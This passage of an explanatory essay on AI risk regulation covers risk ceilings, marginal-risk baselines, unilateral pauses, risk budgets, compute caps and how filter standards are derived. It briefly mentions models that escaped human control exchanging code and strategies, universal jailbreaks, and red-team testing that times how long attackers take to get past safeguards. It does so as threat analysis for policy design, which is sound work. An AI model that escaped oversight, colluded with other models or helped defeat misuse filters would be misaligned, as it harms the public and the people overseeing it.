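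- **Penalties.** Regulators can rarely punish a company for understating the risk of a catastrophe, because many years may pass without a disaster to expose the error. They could instead penalize companies for hiding evidence, and score predictions that they can check soon. A company might have to predict the chance that outside testers will find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. If it said 5 percent for each of ten models and testers succeeded with six, nobody should trust its other estimates.

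These remedies work best against deliberate bias. They do little to correct an error that companies, regulators and reviewers all share, such as failing to foresee the same route to disaster.

### Do safeguard rules avoid the problem?

An inspector can confirm that a filter exists without estimating any risk, but whoever wrote the rule had to judge that the filter would be enough. Lawmakers who require a filter that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests have decided that the remaining 1 percent is tolerable, whether or not they calculated how much harm those requests could do.

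Without estimates, companies may also tolerate very different risks for different dangers. Koessler and colleagues warn that capability thresholds have this weakness. A company might unknowingly accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological catastrophe but only a 1 in a million chance of an equally deadly cyberattack. They add that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause great harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict or too lenient.

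Safeguard rules handle errors better in one way. If a developer's risk estimate is 100 times too low, the developer may conclude that a model meets the ceiling without a filter and release it without one. A safeguard requirement would make the developer include the filter anyway. The people who choose the safeguards can also take their time and hear objections, instead of deciding for each model shortly before its release. But their judgment becomes outdated as models improve. Protections that seemed sufficient for GPT-5.6 Sol might have been far too weak for GPT-6 Astra a few months later.

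### What the estimates can support now

Estimates are most reliable for comparing ways to reduce the same risk. Suppose filter A lets through 5 percent of dangerous requests and filter B lets through 1 percent. If attackers send both filters the same requests, the danger with B is a fifth of the danger with A, whether there are ten attackers or a thousand. The number of attackers is the most uncertain input, and it cancels out of the comparison. Ranking a biological risk against a cyber risk is harder because the uncertain inputs differ, but it can still show where a large gap in protection is likely.

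Estimates can also show that a risk is far above the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 per year and assessors think their figures could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. If they estimate 1 in 20, the risk is over the ceiling even if that figure is 100 times too high, so a regulator could block the model with confidence. The risk is under the ceiling if they estimate 1 in 10 million, even if that figure is 100 times too low. With any estimate between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the risk could be over or under the ceiling. That range includes the biosecurity experts' median estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year for the risk that AI would still add with safeguards in place.

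Koessler and colleagues suggest milder responses than a ban for such cases. A company whose estimate exceeds the limit could be required to notify its board or the regulator, or to have deeper tests done, some of them by outsiders.

The estimates can't yet support a rule that allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 and forbids 2 in 10,000. They also can't show that a model meets a limit as strict as Russell's 1 in 100 million. One overlooked route with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction would put the model's risk at 100 times that limit, even if the rest of the calculation were correct.

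## Does a ceiling on each model limit the risk from all of them?

Suppose a regulator allows each AI model at most a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If fifty models each use the full allowance and fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent per year

Even though every developer complies, the public faces almost fifty times the risk that the rule allows for one model. To keep the total risk to 1 percent, the regulator would have to limit each model to about 0.02 percent.

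### How shared weaknesses change the sum

Real models are unlikely to fail independently. Developers use similar training methods and much of the same data, so a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on many others. In the extreme case, all fifty models fail in exactly the same circumstances, and the chance of any failure is only 0.1 percent per year. The average number of models that fail per year is the same as if they failed independently, but they all fail at once. That is worse for the public if the authorities could contain one failing model but not fifty.

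The risk estimates can share a mistake too. Suppose assessors see a 90 percent chance that each model's yearly risk is 0.01 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is really 0.91 percent and a flaw in their method has hidden this. The average is still 0.1 percent per model, and the total for fifty models averages about 4 percent. But if the flaw exists, it affects all fifty estimates, and the total is about 37 percent per year.

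Fifty products built on one model are closer to one source of risk than to fifty, so adding their risks overstates the chance that something goes wrong. However, a copy of the model may lack the original's filters, so an assessor can't assume it is as safe as the original.

Models whose weights anyone can download accumulate. A developer can end most of the risk from a model it hosts by retiring it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have saved. If developers publish five such models a year, each with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, fifty will be in circulation after ten years, though the older ones may add little risk once better ones are available.

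Models acting together could push the total risk above the simple sum of 5 percent. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that several models that escaped human control might exchange code and strategies, and that an assessor who tests each model alone would miss this danger.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Companies increasingly assess a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, instead of the total risk. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a biological attack was 1 percent before modern AI. It rose to 1.4 percent when a company released its previous model, and to 1.5 percent when a competitor released a stronger one. The company's new model would raise it to 1.6 percent. That is an increase of 0.6 percentage points over a world without modern AI, 0.2 points over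 the company's previous model and 0.1 points over the competitor's. Under a limit of 0.15 points, the new model passes only if the company uses the competitor's model as the baseline.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only 2023-level technology, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, because current practice is inconsistent.

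A post-AI baseline rises with every release, as Raman and colleagues warned. If each release is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the latest baseline, twenty releases can raise a risk from 1 percent to 3 percent while every developer complies. The twentieth release would show an increase of 2 points over the pre-AI baseline, which is 20 times the limit. A developer could also get a single dangerous advance past the rule by releasing it as twenty small updates.

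Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look safe in this way while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls the same problem "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless company releases a dangerous model and the others cite it to justify weakening their own safeguards. At least six of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, openly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

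Comparing new products with existing ones need not make safety worse. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. The baseline can therefore only improve. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

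### When does marginal risk make sense?

The case for marginal risk is that blocking one model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with an attack, and anyone can download a model without filters. If a company adds strict filters to its own model and 95 of the attackers switch to the download, the filters have stopped at most five people, and they may also have turned away thousands of honest biologists.

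A fixed baseline has other drawbacks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The threat from terrorists or criminals can change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that holds to a 2023 standard may fall behind others that don't. Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's. Attackers must already know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a terrorist may know only the most famous chatbot and lack the equipment to run a downloaded model. The company must also judge its competitor's abilities and safeguards correctly, but developers struggle to assess even their own models.

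The argument is even weaker for accidents, because one model's accidents don't replace another's. If a chatbot without safeguards gives one user in a million fatal medical advice, a competitor that has no safeguards and 100 million users causes 100 deaths. A company with 300 million users that drops its own safeguards adds another 300 deaths.

The essay *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. A careless laboratory with a 1 percent chance per month of starting a pandemic has about an 11 percent chance of starting one in a year. If one such laboratory already exists, a second, equally careless one still adds about 10 percentage points to the yearly risk, so the first laboratory's carelessness is almost no excuse for the second's.

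When the total risk is very high, though, each developer's marginal risk can look small. A reader's reply to *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80 percent likely to cause a disaster. The third adds only about 3 percentage points to the total, since at least one of the other two would probably cause a disaster anyway. The same is true of each developer, so their marginal risks add up to only about 10 points, while the total risk is about 99 percent.

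### Could pausing alone make the world less safe?

A company that keeps to an absolute ceiling must stop when it can't get its risk below the limit, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic gave up its promise to do this partly because it thought that pausing alone might increase the total risk. Its argument depends on four premises:

1. The total risk depends on all developers, and some will continue if one company pauses.
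2. The company that pauses will lose its influence over how AI develops.
3. The companies that take the lead will be more careless.
4. The pause will not persuade governments or competitors to act.

The first premise is hard to dispute today, because several companies are close to the frontier and no law would make them all stop. The other three are less certain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the danger has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

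**Would the company lose its influence?** In a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. Doubling the assumed period of fastest AI progress from 18 to 36 months hardly changes the result. But the figure is closer to an assumption than a finding, because the modelers set the follower's catch-up time to 12 months. If it is roughly right, a leader would lose little by pausing for six weeks but would lose its lead by pausing for two years.

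Anthropic fears that a company that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing makes much of this research less useful. It draws on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely, and risk evaluation tracks how close AI is to that level. Evaluation helps only if developers can hold back when AI gets too close to it. A company that stays in the race to study the danger, but would never slow down because of what it found, gains little from its risk evaluations.

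**Would competitors be more careless?** Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, thinks some would. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning", though he doesn't name them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model. In the model, a catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever won, so the risk of one gives neither side a reason to let the other win. Fear of losing the race therefore dominates.

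*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how two competing firms hold back when the danger they share is too large for endless racing. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and once the more advanced firm passes the level that is currently safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance past the safe level and waits for safety or its competitor to catch up. The competitor races until it draws level. If both firms are then at or below the safe level, the competitor has its own reason to keep to a safe pace.

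The risk may have to be very high, however, because the firms in this model care only about profit. If both race from the safe level at a constant yearly risk of disaster λ, they do better than by keeping pace with safety whenever

λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast each firm's profits grow when both race. If safety advances at half the top speed and racing raises profits by 20 percent a year, both firms prefer racing at any risk below 10 percent per year. That threshold is 1,000 times the risk increase that Rule A, the example ceiling from the first section, allows for a deployment. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its competitor responds.

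**Would a pause lead to regulation?** Karnofsky expects the ambiguity Anthropic found in its biology tests to last a long time, and he thinks people would mostly see a pause during that time as a false alarm. He accepts that pausing to raise the alarm might become the best option if the evidence and politics changed. Williams and Freund also take the problem of acting alone seriously, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have prompted action.

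Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei's call in September 2026 for slower development soon won support from the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies. The statements show that competitors will endorse restraint, but not that they will slow down when one of them does. Anthropic's delay is too recent to show whether they will.

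Whether a lone pause helps therefore depends on how large these effects are. Suppose the total risk is 5 percent per year if a careful company continues. If it pauses, its own risk disappears but more careless companies take the lead, and the total rises to 6 percent. If the pause instead prompts rules that bind everyone, the total falls to 3 percent. Pausing reduces the expected risk if the chance of such rules is above 1 in 3. A company that uses this argument has to estimate these numbers, which is no easier than estimating the risk of its own model.

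The argument also sets no limit on risk. Even if the total risk were 50 percent per year, a company could still say that its competitors would be worse. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from pausing and to adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk. Williams and Freund point out that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. The four premises are a reason to oppose a ceiling that only one company observes, but not one that applies to everyone.

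### Sharing one limit

A government could set a maximum risk for all models together, called a risk budget, and divide it among developers. The AI Futures Project's proposed monthly cap applies to each company separately, but a regulator could turn it into a budget by setting the total first. If the national budget were 1 percent per year, five developers might get about 0.2 percent each, and a sixth could enter only if the others gave up part of their shares.

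Each way of dividing the budget has a drawback. Equal shares would not account for how useful each company's models are. Shares based on past risk would reward the companies that took the most risk. An auction would favor the richest companies, though the government could spend the proceeds on safety research.

Developers could also trade their shares, as power plants trade emission allowances. Suppose one company can cut its risk by 0.1 percentage points for $10 million, while the same cut would cost a second company $200 million. If the first makes the cut and sells its unused share to the second, the total risk stays the same and the industry saves $190 million. But trading also rewards companies for underestimating their risk. Suppose two companies are each allowed a risk of 0.3 percent. The first reports 0.1 percent when the true figure is 0.3, and sells the other 0.2 to the second,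 which uses all 0.5. The true total is now about 0.8 percent, although the budget was 0.6.

The regulator would also have to decide how to divide responsibility for risks that models create together. Suppose two models each carry a risk of 0.1 percent alone but 0.5 percent when attackers combine them. If the regulator counts only the risk each model adds when it is released, the first developer uses 0.1 percentage points of the risk budget and the second uses 0.4, which gives developers a reason to rush. The regulator could instead average over both possible orders of release and assign each developer 0.25 points, an average economists call the Shapley value. In the example of the three dangerous developers, this method would assign each about 33 points instead of 3, so the shares would add up to the full 99. But it requires a risk estimate for every combination of models. Ten models have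 1,023 combinations, and fifty have more than a quadrillion, so a regulator would have to group similar models.

A regulator that set a budget for the total risk from all models would need to know about every model that could cause a catastrophe, including those that companies use only internally. A developer that published its model's weights would need a permit for as long as the model remained dangerous, because it could never withdraw the model. A national budget wouldn't cover foreign models that a country's residents can download. A global budget would cover them, but governments would have to agree on the total and check one another's estimates.

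Some proposals would coordinate developers without setting a risk budget. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, with similar standards in different countries. That would hold every developer to one standard, but the total risk could still grow with the number of developers. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

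Mengesha also cites experiments, modeled on climate negotiations, in which a group must invest enough to avert a catastrophe. When players don't know exactly how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A budget based on disputed risk estimates could fail for the same reason.

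## Can other rules hold risk down without a fixed ceiling?

A fixed ceiling on AI risk, like a pollution cap, limits how far developers can offset a safety gain by increasing activity, but it doesn't stop them from doing so. Suppose a regulator allows a developer 10 units of expected harm a year, and the developer's models currently cause 5. The developer may double its customers' use without making the models safer. If it then builds a filter that halves the expected harm per use, it may double use again. Expected harm has then risen from 5 units to 10, even though the filter works and the developer has obeyed the rule throughout.

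Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as a "budget" that developers may "spend". Caputo and colleagues see an advantage in this, because companies have a reason to invent better safeguards if those make it easier to release their systems. But the limit can become a target. A developer that stays at 5 units of risk while its competitors go to 10 loses customers and gains nothing from its restraint. If one ceiling covers the whole industry, competitors can also use up whatever risk a careful company leaves unused, as in the waterbed effect.

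To keep a safety gain for the public, the regulator has to lower the ceiling. Suppose a new filter cuts a developer's harm from 10 units to 4. If the regulator lowers the ceiling to 4, the public keeps the whole gain, but the developer has no room to grow and may not bother to invent the next filter. If the regulator lowers it to 7 instead, the public keeps half of the gain and the developer can still grow by 75 percent. A regulator could also announce cuts of 10 percent a year in advance, so that a company's inventions don't trigger cuts. A ceiling of 10 would fall to about 5.9 after five years.

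### How the alternatives compare

The table shows how total risk would change under different rules if either a better safeguard halved the harm per use or use grew tenfold with the same safeguards. Developers are assumed to expand whenever a rule allows it and expansion is profitable.

| Rule | Safeguards halve the harm per use | Use grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling on total risk | Use can double, so total risk returns to the ceiling | The developer must make each use safer or stop growing |
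| Safeguards that tighten with capability | Use can grow without limit | Total risk rises tenfold |
| Cap on training compute or capability | Use can grow without limit | Total risk rises tenfold |
| Cap on the amount of use | Total risk halves | The rule forbids it |
| Approval for each expansion | The regulator decides | The regulator decides |
| Charge on risk | Each use costs less, so use grows and total risk may rise or fall | Total risk rises tenfold, and so does the bill |

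A cap on use preserves safety gains better than a risk ceiling does. If a developer may answer only a million biology questions a year, a better filter lowers the total harm, and the developer can't offset the reduction by answering more. But the developer gets no reward for the filter, and a more capable model could do more harm with the same million answers. A cap on the number of users is weaker still, because each user can send more requests or run AI agents continuously.

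Safeguards that tighten with capability can offset the danger of more capable models, but not the risk added by wider use. If a new model is ten times as dangerous per use and the rule requires a filter that lets through a tenth as much, the risk per use stays the same. The rule then works like a rate ceiling, so total risk grows with use.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that capability thresholds specify what developers must do but give little guidance on who may obtain the capability. It proposes using the same thresholds to sort users into tiers of access. Something similar has already happened in the United States. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities resembled those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models.

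### Caps on training compute

The most detailed proposal for an international compute cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that wants to postpone superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

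A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed limit. At a threefold yearly improvement, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of yearly improvement from threefold to 60-fold, and at the fastest rate this would take about four months. To hold capability steady, the coalition would have to lower the cap each year by as much as algorithms had improved, and monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

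Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. They would therefore restrict research on better algorithms too, though they admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea.

A compute cap might slow this research by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains from better algorithms appear only in large training runs, so developers who can't do large runs may not discover these gains or benefit from them. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. Under a lasting cap, they might look for algorithms that improve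 small runs instead. This would be a form of offsetting, and nobody has tried such a cap for long enough to measure the effect.

The cap also doesn't restrict the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider current models safe enough to keep using. That is harder to assume now than it was in 2025, because OpenAI has since rated Astra "Critical" for hacking. Limiting use would be much harder than limiting training. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Running a model for longer on each problem can also make it more capable without new training.

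Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in a joint limit. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied the next day that the United States must keep its lead over China (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive behind the proposal concedes the two countries may not be able to agree on a verifiable limit.

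### Limits on how companies use their computing power

A government can also limit the pace of development within its own borders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out the AI Futures Project's four options, which include the monthly risk cap of 1 percent:

1. Pause all improvement of frontier models for a time.
2. Make companies spend at least, for example, 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety work that they publish.
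3. Let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, for example, nine months earlier.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, as judged by outside assessors.

The second option would leave at most 5 percent of a company's computing power for developing more capable models. But because the limit is a share, if the company's computing power grew tenfold, 5 percent would equal half of what it has today. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly.

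Moving computing power from research to customers also increases use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of computing power it spends on improving capabilities from 66 to 20 percent, and the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51 percent. The danger from training stronger models builds up more slowly, but customers use the current ones more than twice as much. This is worthwhile if the current models are fairly safe, but if they are already dangerous, the rule also needs a part that limits misuse.

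Lifland and colleagues call their first three options "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk and consider the fourth, a risk ceiling, the best if a government can run it well. For example, a ceiling would reward companies for switching to algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, while a rule about shares of computing power would not. But a ceiling takes longer to prepare, and because risk estimates are subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or mismanage it more easily.

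### Approvals and charges

A regulator could require approval each time a developer wants to expand. If every doubling of use needed approval, the regulator would get at least three chances to stop a tenfold increase. This works only if the regulator looks at the total each time, because small increases add up. A regulator that compares the total with a consistent standard is enforcing a ceiling, even if it never publishes the figure.

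A charge on risk makes it more expensive without capping it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives the example of a tax equal to an AI system's revenue multiplied by its misalignment, measured from 0 to 1. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a misalignment of 0.2 would pay $2 billion. If its revenue grew tenfold, it would pay $20 billion but still keep 80 cents of every extra dollar, so the tax would do little to discourage growth. If better safety work cut misalignment to 0.1, the company would keep 90 cents and have more reason to expand.

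Governments could more easily tax something they can count. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on the computing operations a company uses and on the tokens it sells (the pieces of text a model produces). A token tax would discourage use, but it would tax a page of insurance codes the same as a page of instructions for making a virus, and it wouldn't fall when a company improved its filters. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on AI could also push activity elsewhere and slow innovation.

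A duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable becomes stricter as use of a model grows, because the same filter then prevents more harm for its cost. But the duty sets no maximum level of risk. Liability gives a developer a reason to consider the total harm it causes, but only up to the amount it could pay.

### Using a ceiling to choose the safeguards

Regulators can also use a ceiling to decide which safeguards to require, and then enforce only the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses its safety goals this way. Suppose its engineers find that at a typical plant, losing both outside power and the backup generators would severely damage the core once in 20,000 years of operation. That is half the limit set by the commission's goal, which is less than once in 10,000 years for all causes together. The commission could then require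 every plant to add a generator if the safety gain was substantial and justified the cost. Inspectors would check for the generator without recalculating each plant's risk.

Aviation regulators similarly require a stricter software development process when a failure would be more severe. In both cases, officials use uncertain estimates to write the rules, but a small change in an estimate doesn't affect whether a particular plant or aircraft passes.

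Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI. A company or regulator would first set a risk ceiling, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the ceiling without more protection. Developers would base their decisions mainly on that level, called the capability threshold. Whoever sets the threshold should also consider expert judgment and sound design principles, such as having more than one layer of protection. Developers could still compare the estimated risk with the ceiling before a major release, in case the threshold was wrong or out of date.

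Companies rarely link their capability thresholds explicitly to a risk ceiling. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

The framework by Campos and colleagues at SaferAI pairs two kinds of measurement in if-then rules. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through a model's abilities, and a key control indicator measures how well the protections work. In the framework's fictional example, if a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, the developer must reach level 3 on a scale of security against theft. This rule is meant to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent.

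The control indicators cover security against theft or escape, safeguards on use, and evidence that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm on its own. If a developer can't meet a control target, it must pause development until it can. Developers would do most of the planning before training begins, when no finished model is waiting for release and commercial pressure is lower. They would also watch for outside changes, such as more criminals using AI.

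### From a limit to a filter

The derivation below starts from Rule A, which lets a deployment raise the yearly chance of an attack killing over 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. All the other figures are invented.

1. **Set a target.** To leave a safety margin, the regulator aims for half the limit, or 1 in 20,000.
2. **Estimate the attempts.** Experts expect 20 serious attempts a year by people who can use the model.
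3. **Find the capability trigger.** With 20 attempts, risk reaches the target when unrestricted help from the model adds 1 in 400,000 to each attempt's chance of success (1/20,000 ÷ 20). Experts judge that a model gives this much help once it can complete 50 percent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. Any model that scores higher needs safeguards.
4. **Assess the new model.** It completes 80 percent of the tasks, and experts judge that it would add 1 in 20,000 to each attempt's chance of success. Without safeguards, the added risk would be 20 × 1/20,000, or 1 in 1,000 a year.
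5. **Work out how many attackers the safeguards must stop.** The target is a twentieth of that risk, so at most 5 percent of attackers may get through.
6. **Turn this into a standard for the filter.** Suppose an attacker can try 20 times before the company closes the account, and one success is enough to get the model's full help. If the filter misses a share m of requests, the attacker's chance of getting through is 1 − (1 − m)²⁰. Keeping this below 5 percent requires m to be below about 1 in 390.

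An inspector can test whether a filter misses fewer than 1 in 390 dangerous requests, which is far easier than testing for a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year. Each attacker gets many tries, so the filter has to block about 99.7 percent of dangerous requests to stop 95 percent of attackers. The standard would have to be stricter in practice, because real attackers learn from failed tries and Step 6 assumes they don't.

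Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, avoid this assumption by measuring time. Testers record how long it takes them to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of dangerous requests. Suppose an attacker would need 30 days with an unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 90. If only 5 percent of attackers would keep going that long, the safeguards meet the standard in step 5. However, experts would have to guess how long attackers would keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

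### What changes when use grows

Suppose the developer opens the model to many more people and the expected number of attempts rises from 20 to 200 a year. The ceiling and the model stay the same, but the regulator has to recalculate the rest:

| | 20 attempts a year | 200 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of success per attempt that triggers safeguards | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4 million |
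| Yearly risk the model would add without safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Share of attackers who may get through | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of dangerous requests the filter may miss | 1 in 390 | 1 in 4,000 |

If the developer kept the old filter, the added risk would be 5 in 10,000, five times what Rule A allows, even though the filter would still pass its original test. The capability trigger also falls, so weaker models that needed no safeguards before may need them now. With the safety margin, attempts could double to 40 before the risk exceeds the limit, so a regulator could require a new calculation at 30.

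The calculation depends on the number of attempts, which may not grow in proportion to the number of users. For example, once everyone who wants to attack already has access, additional users add fewer attempts.

The choice of indicator determines whether anyone notices growth in use. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring safeguards on use either with a test score or by counting how many requests get past them each month. If use grows tenfold, the test score stays the same, but the monthly count rises about tenfold, so the developer knows to recalculate.

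Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep attacking the safeguards after release, and that the developer have one month to respond if the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days to prepare. Their risk model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so a developer using it would have to update that number as the AI model spread.

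If the developer can't build a filter that misses fewer than 1 in 4,000 requests, it has to restrict access until there are fewer attempts, or offer a less capable model. Campos and colleagues expect that offering a less capable model will be common, because developers have few ways to reduce the most serious risks and can more easily change what a model can do. They acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that meeting a control target keeps risk below the ceiling.
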